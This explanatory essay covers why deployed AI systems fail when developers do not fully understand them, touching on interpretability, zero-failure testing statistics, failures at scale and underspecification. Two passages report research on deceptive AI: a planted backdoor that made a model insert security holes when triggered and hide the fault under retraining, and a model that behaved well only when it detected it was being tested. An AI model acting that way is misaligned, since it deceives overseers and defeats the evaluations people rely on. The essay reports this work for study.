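# How Deployed AI Systems Fail When Their Developers Do Not Fully Understand Them

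## What developers know and do not know about a trained model

Most AI systems now in use rely on a trained model, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to data rather than from rules that a person wrote. Companies, hospitals and public agencies deploy these systems on real cases to answer questions, write software, drive taxis or identify patients who may need help. Before release, developers measure how often the model is right. Because of the way they make these models, even an excellent average can leave them unaware of where the model goes wrong, and any fault they miss is present in every copy.

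### How training produces a model that nobody wrote

Nearly all leading models are neural networks. A network converts its input to numbers and passes them through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives, and a weight on each connection sets how strongly one neuron affects the next. These weights make up most of the model's parameters. For each training example, an algorithm measures the error in the network's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error.

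The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes several stages in developing general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they train it further on chosen examples, or reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't. Engineers then connect the model to filters, search tools and an interface to make the system that customers use.

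During these stages, nobody writes down how the model should get from a question to an answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, states that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025), who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the work to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species and supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, but cannot predict the exact shape the plant will take.

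Developers know a model's training procedure, its test scores and the exact value of every parameter. With the parameters, a person could in principle calculate the model's answer to one question by hand and still have little idea how it would answer the next. A business that builds its product on another company's model often has less information, because it can only send inputs and read outputs.

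### Mechanism, typical behaviour and limits

"Understanding a model" can mean knowing its mechanism (how it computes an answer), its typical behaviour (what it does on typical inputs), or its limits (where it stops behaving well).

Definitions from Barez and colleagues make the difference exact. A model is a function *f* from a set *X* of possible inputs to a set of outputs. Behavioural study examines the output *f*(*x*) for every input *x* in a finite test set *D*, while mechanistic study examines the parameters and internal computations that produce the output. Typical behaviour is then what *f* does on *D* and on similar inputs. The limits concern the rest of *X*, and for a chatbot *X* contains every text that anyone might type.

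Developers know a trained model's typical behaviour well, but they understand only parts of the mechanism behind it. They know mainly the limits that somebody has already run into. Amodei argues that the only way to discover a jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, is by trying. Understanding the mechanism could reveal limits that tests miss. Two models can give the same answers on a whole test set, and so get the same score, even if one of them depends on a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

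An average can conceal a model's complete failure on one type of input. In an invented example, two models are tested on 10,000 chest X-rays, 9,900 from fixed machines and 100 from portable bedside machines. Model A reads every fixed-machine image correctly and every portable image incorrectly, while Model B misreads 1% of each type. Both models are 99% accurate overall.

| Correct readings | Fixed machine (9,900 images) | Portable machine (100 images) | All 10,000 images |
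|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 (99%) |
| Model B | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 (99%) |

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy in each group, weighted by the group's share of cases. For Model A, that is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. The model gives a wrong reading for every patient too ill to leave the bed, but these patients make up only 1% of cases, so the failure lowers overall accuracy by one percentage point.

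Model A has a *failure mode*, a recurring way of going wrong that has a recognisable trigger or pattern. A *corner case* is a rare input or combination of conditions that may make a system behave differently from usual, such as a portable image of a patient who has a pacemaker and only one lung. Many corner cases cause no trouble, but nobody knows beforehand which ones will cause it.

The usual check before release does not catch the fault in Model A. A *held-out test* uses examples that developers keep back from training but draw from the same source. About 1% of its images are therefore also from portable machines, and Model A again scores about 99%. Splitting the score by type of machine would expose the fault, but only if a developer thought to do so and the machine had been recorded for each image. Images also differ by ward, age, body position, scanner software and any combination of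 these, and no one has a list of all the groups worth checking. A *stress test*, which uses inputs that developers choose to differ from the training data in a known way, has the same weakness. Testing a thousand portable images would reveal the fault, but developers would choose those images only if they already suspected portable machines.

If the hospital opens a new ward and the portable share rises from 1% to 20%, Model A's accuracy drops to 80%, although its weights have not changed. The change in inputs is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs in training or testing and the inputs in use. The developer could have avoided the harm by restricting the model's *operating conditions*, the places, inputs and circumstances for which a system is meant. Model A would have made no errors on this test if it had been used only with fixed machines, but the developer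 would have had to know the model's limits to set that restriction.

Real tests have further problems. Barez and colleagues report that even a single copy of a benchmark (a standard public test) in the training text can inflate a model's score. Models also reach the top of a benchmark long before they have the broader ability its designers care about, and after that the score gives no information about the failures that remain. If a developer keeps updating the model after release, the old results apply to a version that is no longer running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the result an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

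### Bugs and learned failures

Ordinary software also fails, sometimes badly, but searching for the cause is different from searching for it in a trained model. In Amodei's example, a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that feature in. If the app charges the tip twice, a programmer can reproduce the fault, trace it to the line responsible, change the line and run the case again. The line also helps the programmer identify which other orders went wrong.

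Model A has no faulty line of code. The code that runs it multiplies and adds correctly. The fault lies in the values of many weights, most of which probably contribute to correct readings too. Goodfire, a startup that studies the internals of models, writes in *on optimism for interpretability* that when models break, no error message points to a specific problem and developers "simply retrain them with different data". Retraining may remove the fault, shift it, or damage something that worked before, and the developer has to test the model again to find out which. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, already warned in 2021 in *Five AI Fails (And How We Can Learn From Them)* that even designers may not know which factors drive a model's decisions.

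Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. The fault survived the standard remedies, including further training on good examples and adversarial training, which uses inputs that provoke the bad behaviour. Adversarial training often made the problem worse because the model got better at concealing the fault. The fault probably survived because the model already behaves well without the trigger, so training has no error to correct and doesn't change the weights responsible. Hubinger and colleagues planted this fault on purpose, so their result doesn't show how often such faults arise on their own. It does show that a model can pass its tests after retraining and still have the fault.

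Developers can trace some failures to their cause. A deployed system contains ordinary code around the model, and bugs there can be traced as in any other software. Researchers can also sometimes link a learned behaviour to particular training examples or parts of the network. But someone has to notice a failure before anyone can look for its cause, and a model's misreading of an X-ray looks just like a correct reading. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential failures in deployed systems look enough like normal operation for users to overlook them. It is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common such failures are.

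### How far researchers can see inside

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September 2026 every frontier lab had a team dedicated to working out what its own AI was doing. The main field is *mechanistic interpretability*, in which researchers study a network's internal computations and test their explanations by changing those computations and watching the effect. Their great advantage over neuroscientists is that they can record every neuron at once and turn any of them up or down.

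Many neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common, which held interpretability research back. The leading explanation, superposition, was that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the neurons' activity into "features" that each match one concept. In April 2025 Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and guessed that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If Claude 3 Sonnet contains a billion, about 3% of its features had been found. Anthropic's researchers had also traced a small number of circuits by hand, and expected there to be millions. A circuit is a chain in which one feature activates another. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas"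 feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with a "capital" feature leads to the answer "Austin". Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems with measurable results. They discuss an example from Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for harmful or deceptive conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of bad behaviour on these tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at telling tests from real use, and it behaved well when it detected a test. When researchers found the model's internal signal for "this is a test" and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The subtraction was only partly effective, so 8% may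 not be the true figure either. Still, the researchers were able to show that the 0% score was wrong without a full account of how the model works.

The most optimistic claim so far comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026), which argues that the field misread its own evidence and that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, in models of up to trillions of parameters. The best-known evidence for superposition was a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, now thinks it responds to a V shape common to both. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer had made sense to anyone, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata offers all this as a working hypothesis. *Neurons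 as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, finds that neurons in language models are sparse and predictable and can be described briefly.

Not everyone accepts the October essay. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals is understood. "Most neurons" and "less than 0.01%" probably measure different things. A researcher could correctly label every neuron in a network and still not know what the neurons do together on a new kind of input.

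That last kind of knowledge would reveal a model's limits, but it remains scarce. Barez and colleagues point out in their November 2026 survey that most methods for tracing circuits explain how a model produces one token, a word or piece of a word. An agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps, may produce many thousands. They also find that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained, are hard to apply to the largest models and work poorly under distribution shift. The last problem is the most serious for anyone deploying a model, because an explanation that holds only for familiar inputs fails on the unfamiliar ones, where tests are also unreliable. They describe the question of whether understanding a model's mechanism makes it safer as "largely untested".

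### The comparison with human experts

Nobody fully understands human experts either. A hospital cannot read a diagnostic rule out of a radiologist's brain, so it relies on exams and a track record, much as a developer relies on test scores. Henry (2026), in the blog post *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, points out that even for a worm with 302 neurons, biologists have had the complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what it does. Henry concludes that incomplete understanding is ordinary in a young field.

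People are not fully understood either, but they differ from one another and work slowly. A radiologist who misreads portable images has colleagues who read them correctly, and can read only a limited number each day. Every copy of Model A misreads all portable images, in every hospital that uses it, as fast as the images arrive.

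## What calculation shows about testing, speed and scale

A developer can use simple probability to work out how much a test with no failures proves, how soon a rare fault will appear in use, and how many errors will accumulate before someone stops them. These calculations don't require knowing how the model works internally, so they suit systems that nobody fully understands.

### What a clean test proves

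Suppose a developer runs a model on *n* test cases and sees no failures. The true *failure rate*, the share of uses in which the system fails, may be zero, or the developer may have been lucky. Call this rate *p*. If each case fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, then a single case goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. By convention, statisticians look for the value of *p* that would make a clean run only 5% likely, and treat it as the highest failure rate still compatible with the result:

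(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the *rule of three*, a developer who sees no failures in 300 tests can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 1%. With no failures in 3,000 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that it is at most 0.1%.

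Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained the rule to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations without any deaths or complications. They took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. It already works quite well for 20 cases, where it gives a maximum rate of 15% and the exact figure is 14%. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The highest rates of such injuries compatible with these results still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

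A small test gives a high upper bound on a system's failure rate, however good the system is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who use the upper bound to be conservative may regret it when they base a later decision on that number. For example, a hospital might compare a new model that has passed all 300 of its tests with an old one known to fail in 0.5% of cases. Judged by its upper bound of 1%, the new model looks twice as bad as the old one, although it failed none of its tests. The article argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", and so recommends combining the test result with everything else known about the system.

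The rule requires much more testing when failures are rare and serious. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more often than human drivers do. In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 32,719 people, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without causing a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Testing for more common events takes much less driving. The same fleet could show in two months that it injures people no more often than human drivers do, and in one month that it crashes no more often, provided that it had no injuries or crashes in those periods.

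Even good cars would often fail the 275-million-mile test. Cars as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing it without a death. Cars twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and cars ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the distances needed for cars that do sometimes kill. To measure a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%, testers would need to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, they would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. If the cars were only 5% safer, they would need 215 billion miles. Robotaxi companies have since driven many more miles carrying passengers, but that evidence comes after release.

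Aviation engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier. Civil aircraft rules call for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this demand isn't absurd, because even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over a 30-year lifetime. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

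In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so a test of one copy would take, on average, more than a million years to produce a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the expected wait to 114 years. They also explain why software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. Its faults are there from the start, but the inputs that trigger them arrive by chance. The same is true of a trained model whose weights no longer change.

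Systems that make few decisions can be tested much faster than they run. If a system handles one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's million years of testing would take only 1.3 years. Nobody can get a similar speedup for a flight controller that processes ten inputs a second. Many AI systems could be tested faster than they run, since a computer can put millions of stored loan applications through a model overnight. However, testers also need the right answer for each application, and finding it usually takes much longer than running the model.

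Littlewood and Strigini came to the same conclusion by starting from what an observer believes. In their calculation, if an observer who initially has no idea how reliable a system is sees it run for *t* hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another *s* hours without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing before giving it an even chance of lasting a billion more. Anyone who wants to claim more needs good reasons from outside the test, such as long experience with similar products. But Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are. Developers of trained models have a similar problem with a new version of their own model, because they don't know everything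 that retraining has changed.

Finding and fixing faults one by one improves reliability more slowly as testing goes on. In test data that Littlewood and Strigini examined from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the ones that remain cause failures only rarely. In data they cite from some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

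Most uses of AI don't need to meet standards close to aviation's, and a developer can measure an overall error rate of 1% quite precisely with a few thousand examples. Errors that are both rare and very harmful are the problem. One answer, which Littlewood and Strigini discuss, is to avoid relying on extreme reliability. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants had to have separate protection.

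### How scale turns rare failures into daily ones

A fault that causes one error in 5,000 years hardly matters on a single machine, but it causes an error about every two days across a million machines running at once.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each use and people use it *N* times a day, the expected number of failures is *Np* a day. At a failure rate of one in a million and a million uses a day, that is an average of one failure a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or about 63%, and it rises to 95% over three days. A test of 10,000 cases before release would have had only a 1% chance of revealing the fault.

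Developers can look for such faults with a staged release, in which they give a new version to a small share of users, watch for trouble and then extend it to more. The rule of three also gives the number of uses they need, if *p* is now the known quantity and *n* the unknown. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure even once, they need about three million uses. Suppose the first stage gets 1% of a million daily uses:

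| True failure rate | Uses needed for a 95% chance of one failure | Time at 10,000 uses a day | Failures per day after full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 days | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 300 days | 1 |

If the first stage lasts a week, it will probably catch any failure more common than about 1 in 23,000. A failure at that rate would then happen 43 times a day in full service. So a staged release protects well against common faults but poorly against rare ones. It protects even less well if the first users are employees or volunteers who use the system differently from everyone else.

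Users or staff also have to notice a failure. If they recognise only one in ten, the three million uses become 30 million. For language models, researchers have tried to forecast rare failures statistically from much smaller samples.

### Errors before anyone stops them

Once a faulty system is in use, the number of errors depends on how fast it works and how long people take to stop it:

errors before correction = decisions per day × error rate × (detection delay + time to stop)

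The *detection delay* is the time between the first harmful error and someone recognising the problem. The time to stop is the time staff then take to confirm the fault, decide what to do, and either switch the system off or carry out a *rollback*, which replaces the faulty version with an earlier one.

If a benefits agency's system decides 50,000 claims a day and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 500 errors a day. If staff take five days to recognise the problem and two more to stop the system, it will have made 3,500 errors by then.

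The agency also made errors before it had the system. To do the same work, it would need 1,000 clerks, each handling 50 claims a day. If they got 2% of claims wrong, they would make 7,000 errors in the same week, twice as many as the system. The number of errors is therefore a stronger objection to the clerks than to the system.

The better objection is about who suffers from the errors. The clerks make theirs because they are tired, hurried or distracted, and each clerk makes about seven a week on all sorts of claims. The system's errors could all fall on the same kind of claim. Suppose that 1% of claimants are seasonal workers with irregular incomes, and that the system gets every one of their claims wrong and every other claim right:

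| Wrong decisions in a week | Seasonal workers (3,500 claims) | Everyone else (346,500 claims) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 clerks | 70 | 6,930 | 7,000 |
| AI system | 3,500 | 0 | 3,500 |

The risk of a wrong decision has risen from 2% to 100% for seasonal workers and fallen from 2% to zero for everyone else. Applying again doesn't help the seasonal workers, because the system will repeat its mistake, whereas a second clerk would probably have got the claim right.

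Concentrated errors could be easier to detect than scattered ones, because 3,500 similar complaints form a pattern that 7,000 unrelated errors lack. But this only works if the same person or team sees the complaints. If claimants don't know the decision was wrong, or each assumes their own case is unusual, the delay could be much longer than five days.

How much a faster system adds to the total number of errors depends on how people detect them. If the agency finds errors through a monthly audit, the delay is fixed, so a system that works ten times as fast makes ten times as many errors before the audit. If complaints alert the staff, speed matters less at first. Suppose it takes 500 errors to produce a complaint that someone investigates. The original system makes that many in a day, and one that is ten times as fast makes them in about two and a half hours. Staff then need the same two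 days to stop either system, and in that time the original makes 1,000 more errors and the fast one makes 10,000. For very fast systems, shortening the time to stop, for example with an automatic cut-off that doesn't wait for a meeting, may therefore prevent more errors than shortening the detection delay further.

The formula counts errors without accounting for how much harm each one does. Nobody can undo a fatal crash, but an agency can repay money it wrongly withheld. Even then, repayment won't fully repair the harm if the claimant has lost their home in the meantime.

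### When every copy makes the same error

Running many copies of one system doesn't change the expected number of errors, but it can change how they bunch together. Let there be *N* copies, each with a probability *p* of making an error on a given occasion. Let *ρ* (rho) be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if the copies always fail together. The expected total is *Np* in either case. The variance, the average squared distance from that total, is

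variance = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

Each copy adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance. Each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of copies adds *ρp*(1 − *p*), because errors that tend to occur together push the total further from its average. Adding these up gives the formula.

In a fleet of 4,488 vehicles, each with a 1% chance of an error, the expected number of errors is about 45. If the drivers are independent, *ρ* is 0 and the variance is about 44. The standard deviation is the square root of that, so the total is usually 45, give or take about 7. If the vehicles are identical copies and all face the same scene, *ρ* is 1, and either every vehicle makes an error or none does. There is then a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 4,488.

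The average is still 45, so measuring average accuracy wouldn't distinguish the two fleets. The difference matters because a city with enough tow trucks for 45 stranded cars can cope with 52 but not with 4,488.

Even a weak correlation can cause trouble. With a *ρ* of 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 7 to 45, as large as the average. The fleet contains about 20 million ordered pairs of vehicles, so a tiny correlation in each pair adds up.

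Real vehicles that run the same software are usually on different streets facing different scenes, so their errors may be close to independent. Their errors become more correlated when many of them meet the same difficulty at once, such as a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights, a snowstorm or a faulty map update. A fleet could therefore have a good record for years before its first mass failure. Butler and Finelli give a similar example with separately written programs that fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently.

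One popular remedy for software errors is to have several teams write programs for the same task and let the programs vote on each answer. Suppose three programs each give a wrong answer once in a million runs, and run once a second. The chance that two of them fail together within an hour is about one in 100 million if they fail independently, but could be as high as one in 100 if they don't. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. According to Littlewood and Strigini, this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Researchers have since looked for the same effect in AI models from different companies.

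Copies have advantages too. When a developer corrects a fault, the correction can reach every copy overnight. To correct 1,000 clerks, an agency has to write to them, train them, check that they remember, and then train their replacements. A mile driven by one copy is also evidence about all the others, which isn't true of human drivers. At Kalra and Paddock's speed, 4,488 identical cars could finish the 275 million miles in a little over three months.

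But a bad correction reaches every copy just as quickly. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much less reliable a fix can make a program. They report that in some large systems, fixes eventually stopped helping on average, because each was as likely to make things worse as better. They saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the new version for a long time without seeing it fail.

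### Where the assumptions break down

Using the rule of three requires assuming that the test cases are independent, that the conditions of use match the test, and that failures are recognisable. Each assumption can be wrong in practice.

Test cases often resemble one another. Suppose a developer writes 30 questions for a chatbot and uses a program to rephrase each of them in 100 ways. If the chatbot passes all 3,000 tests, its failure rate seems to be below 0.1%. But if it always passes or fails every wording of a question together, the developer has really run only 30 tests, and the bound is 10%. If the results for different wordings have a correlation of just 0.1, the 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the bound is about 1.1%. (The calculation divides 3,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.1, the same bracket as in the variance formula.) Testing a self-driving car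 on the same few sunny streets has the same weakness.

Operating conditions also change. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Similarly, the X-ray model became less accurate when the hospital opened a new ward.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) argues that every update to a car's software potentially invalidates the experience gathered before it, and that changes in the surroundings may do the same. Taken literally, this means a fleet with weekly updates never has more than a week of evidence. Even 4,488 cars driving day and night would cover only about 19 million miles in that time. With no deaths, that would put their fatality rate below 16 per 100 million miles, a bound about 15 times the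 human rate. Discarding everything learned before a small update is surely too strict. But to keep counting the earlier miles, a developer needs a reason to think the update didn't affect safety, which is hard to show with a trained model.

The death rate for human drivers isn't fixed either. Kalra and Paddock note that in the US it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, largely because of better vehicle design. Koopman adds that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering comparison, for example by comparing their own record in low-risk conditions with a human average that includes dangerous conditions.

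Deaths are easy to recognise as failures, but crashes are harder to count. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that the true US crash rate may be about 382 per 100 million miles, double the reported rate of 190. For a chatbot, reviewers may not even agree on which answers count as harmful. If they recognise only half of the failures they see, the upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no recorded failures rises from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

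This problem has become more important as computing has become cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that engineers can now simulate much longer tests than in 1993. But more of the doubt then concerns the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each output is right. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that other writers had attributed to them. How much reliability a developer can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

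### Accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems

The calculations above all count errors in a single task. They leave out accidents in which several small failures, each harmless by itself, combine. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of such accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, that the accident began with four failures. Three had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four separately. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and more than half of the reactor core melted.

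Perrow traces such accidents to two properties of a system. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways the designers didn't foresee. The other is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can replace an absent teacher or put off a decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand its failure even if they can't stop it. Perrow argues that a system with both properties will eventually have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent one. He therefore called such accidents "normal", though they may be very rare.

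Both properties affect the formula for errors before correction. In a complex system, people take longer to work out what is going wrong, so the detection delay grows. In a tightly coupled one, the damage spreads further during each hour of that delay. Perrow lists software failures among possible new risks of this kind. But a model misreading every portable X-ray would be, in Perrow's terms, a component failure rather than a normal accident. Component failures are much more common, and people could have prevented them. The theory applies better where a model's output goes straight into other automated systems that act on it before a person has looked.

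Perrow concluded that society should abandon the most dangerous of these systems, shrink them or redesign them. The main criticism is that this is too pessimistic. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that complexity and tight coupling raise the risk of accidents, but not that they make accidents inevitable. Perrow's case depends on the premise that safety measures make a system more complex and so cause new accidents. The three researchers accept this for redundancy, the use of backup parts and extra protective devices. In 1966, for instance, a piece of metal fitted as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But they consider redundancy one of the least effective ways to make a system safe. Engineers can also remove a hazard altogether, simplify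 the design, or loosen the links between its parts. Air traffic control is safe largely because it divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake in time. Engineers can also limit the damage from accidents whose causes they didn't foresee, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks.

Others doubt that the theory is precise enough to test. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that it covers only a very small class of accidents and that its concepts are poorly defined. Perrow's own entry gives some support to the first objection, because it classes the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the *Challenger* space shuttle as avoidable mistakes rather than normal accidents. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that no clean record, however long, can rule out a future accident. That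 is true of any rare event. A long record still puts an upper limit on the accident rate, but a theory that predicts only an eventual accident gives no rate to compare with that limit.

The criticism from Dulac and colleagues is the most useful for people who deploy AI, because they can act on it. The benefits agency could loosen the coupling in its system by holding each decision for seven days before it takes effect. Staff who needed a week to find and stop the fault could then cancel all 3,500 errors before they reached anyone, but every claimant would wait a week longer for an answer. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge this kind of drawback. Designers choose tight coupling because it often makes a system more efficient, and engineers alone cannot settle how much efficiency to give up for safety.

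## Experiments on models that score alike and fail differently

Models A and B, the two invented X-ray readers, had the same overall accuracy but failed on different patients. Real training runs produce such pairs too. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same models many times with tiny changes. The resulting copies had nearly equal held-out scores but behaved differently on other inputs. The image models in that experiment and in two medical experiments from 2018 and 2019 are now old. Researchers have since run similar tests on language models, with better but uneven results.

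### Underspecification

A random seed, a number nobody chooses for its effect on behaviour, sets a model's starting weights before training. If many sets of weights do equally well on held-out data, the seed can determine which set the developer gets.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with about the same held-out performance, even when the architecture and the training data stay fixed. These models all have close to the lowest achievable expected error on data from the training source. Underspecification causes trouble when they behave differently on data from elsewhere, because a procedure that selects only for low error on the training source picks among them arbitrarily.

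Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast with two unknowns: *β*, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and *D*, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D* per day, so forecasters can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not *β* and *D* separately. For instance, a growth rate of 0.2 fits both a one-day infection with a *β* of 1.2 and a 20-day infection with a *β* of 0.25. But the standard model predicts that 1.5% of the population will be infectious at the peak of the one-day infection, compared with 48% at the peak of the 20-day infection.

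A neural network has millions of parameters, so D'Amour and colleagues retrained several networks with new random seeds, checked that their scores on held-out data were still nearly equal, and gave every copy the same stress tests.

| Task | Copies | Held-out test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs (ResNet-50, a standard model) | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
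| Classifying photographs (BiT, a larger model) | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to (BERT, an early language model) | 100 | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation between the model's gender associations and the share of women in each job: 0.26 to 0.51 |

A copy's held-out score gave little or no indication of its stress-test result. Copies with equal scores also disagreed on ordinary images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on an average of 16% of the held-out photographs and 51% of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings.

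For medical imaging, the team used a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs and was designed for real clinics. They repeated the last stage of training ten times with different random starting weights, then tested the copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 images in the standard test, and the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the difference (*p* = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new camera. A clinic that bought such a camera could have been using a better or worse copy without knowing it.

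The evidence from a model that classifies skin conditions was weaker. Variation between copies looked systematic for only one of the four skin types analysed (*p* = 0.03), and a single such result among four could be due to chance.

They also trained several copies of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, then changed the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that weren't needed for the diagnosis. Performance fell by different amounts in different copies. In two copies that differed only in their random seed, the decisions that changed were mostly about different patients or times. The copies had relied partly on hospital routine, such as when staff order tests, as well as on the patient's condition. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on held-out data.

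The seed explains only part of these failures. Pixelation reduced the average accuracy of ResNet-50 by 56 points, and the standard deviation between copies was only 2.4 points, so most of the loss was common to all of them. But the seed mattered much more for gender associations. The team changed little except seeds, so they probably underestimated how much models could differ if developers varied other routine choices.

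A developer can train several copies, run stress tests and keep the best one, but still has to know which test matters. The copies' results on different stress tests were usually only weakly correlated, so the best copy on one test may be mediocre on another.

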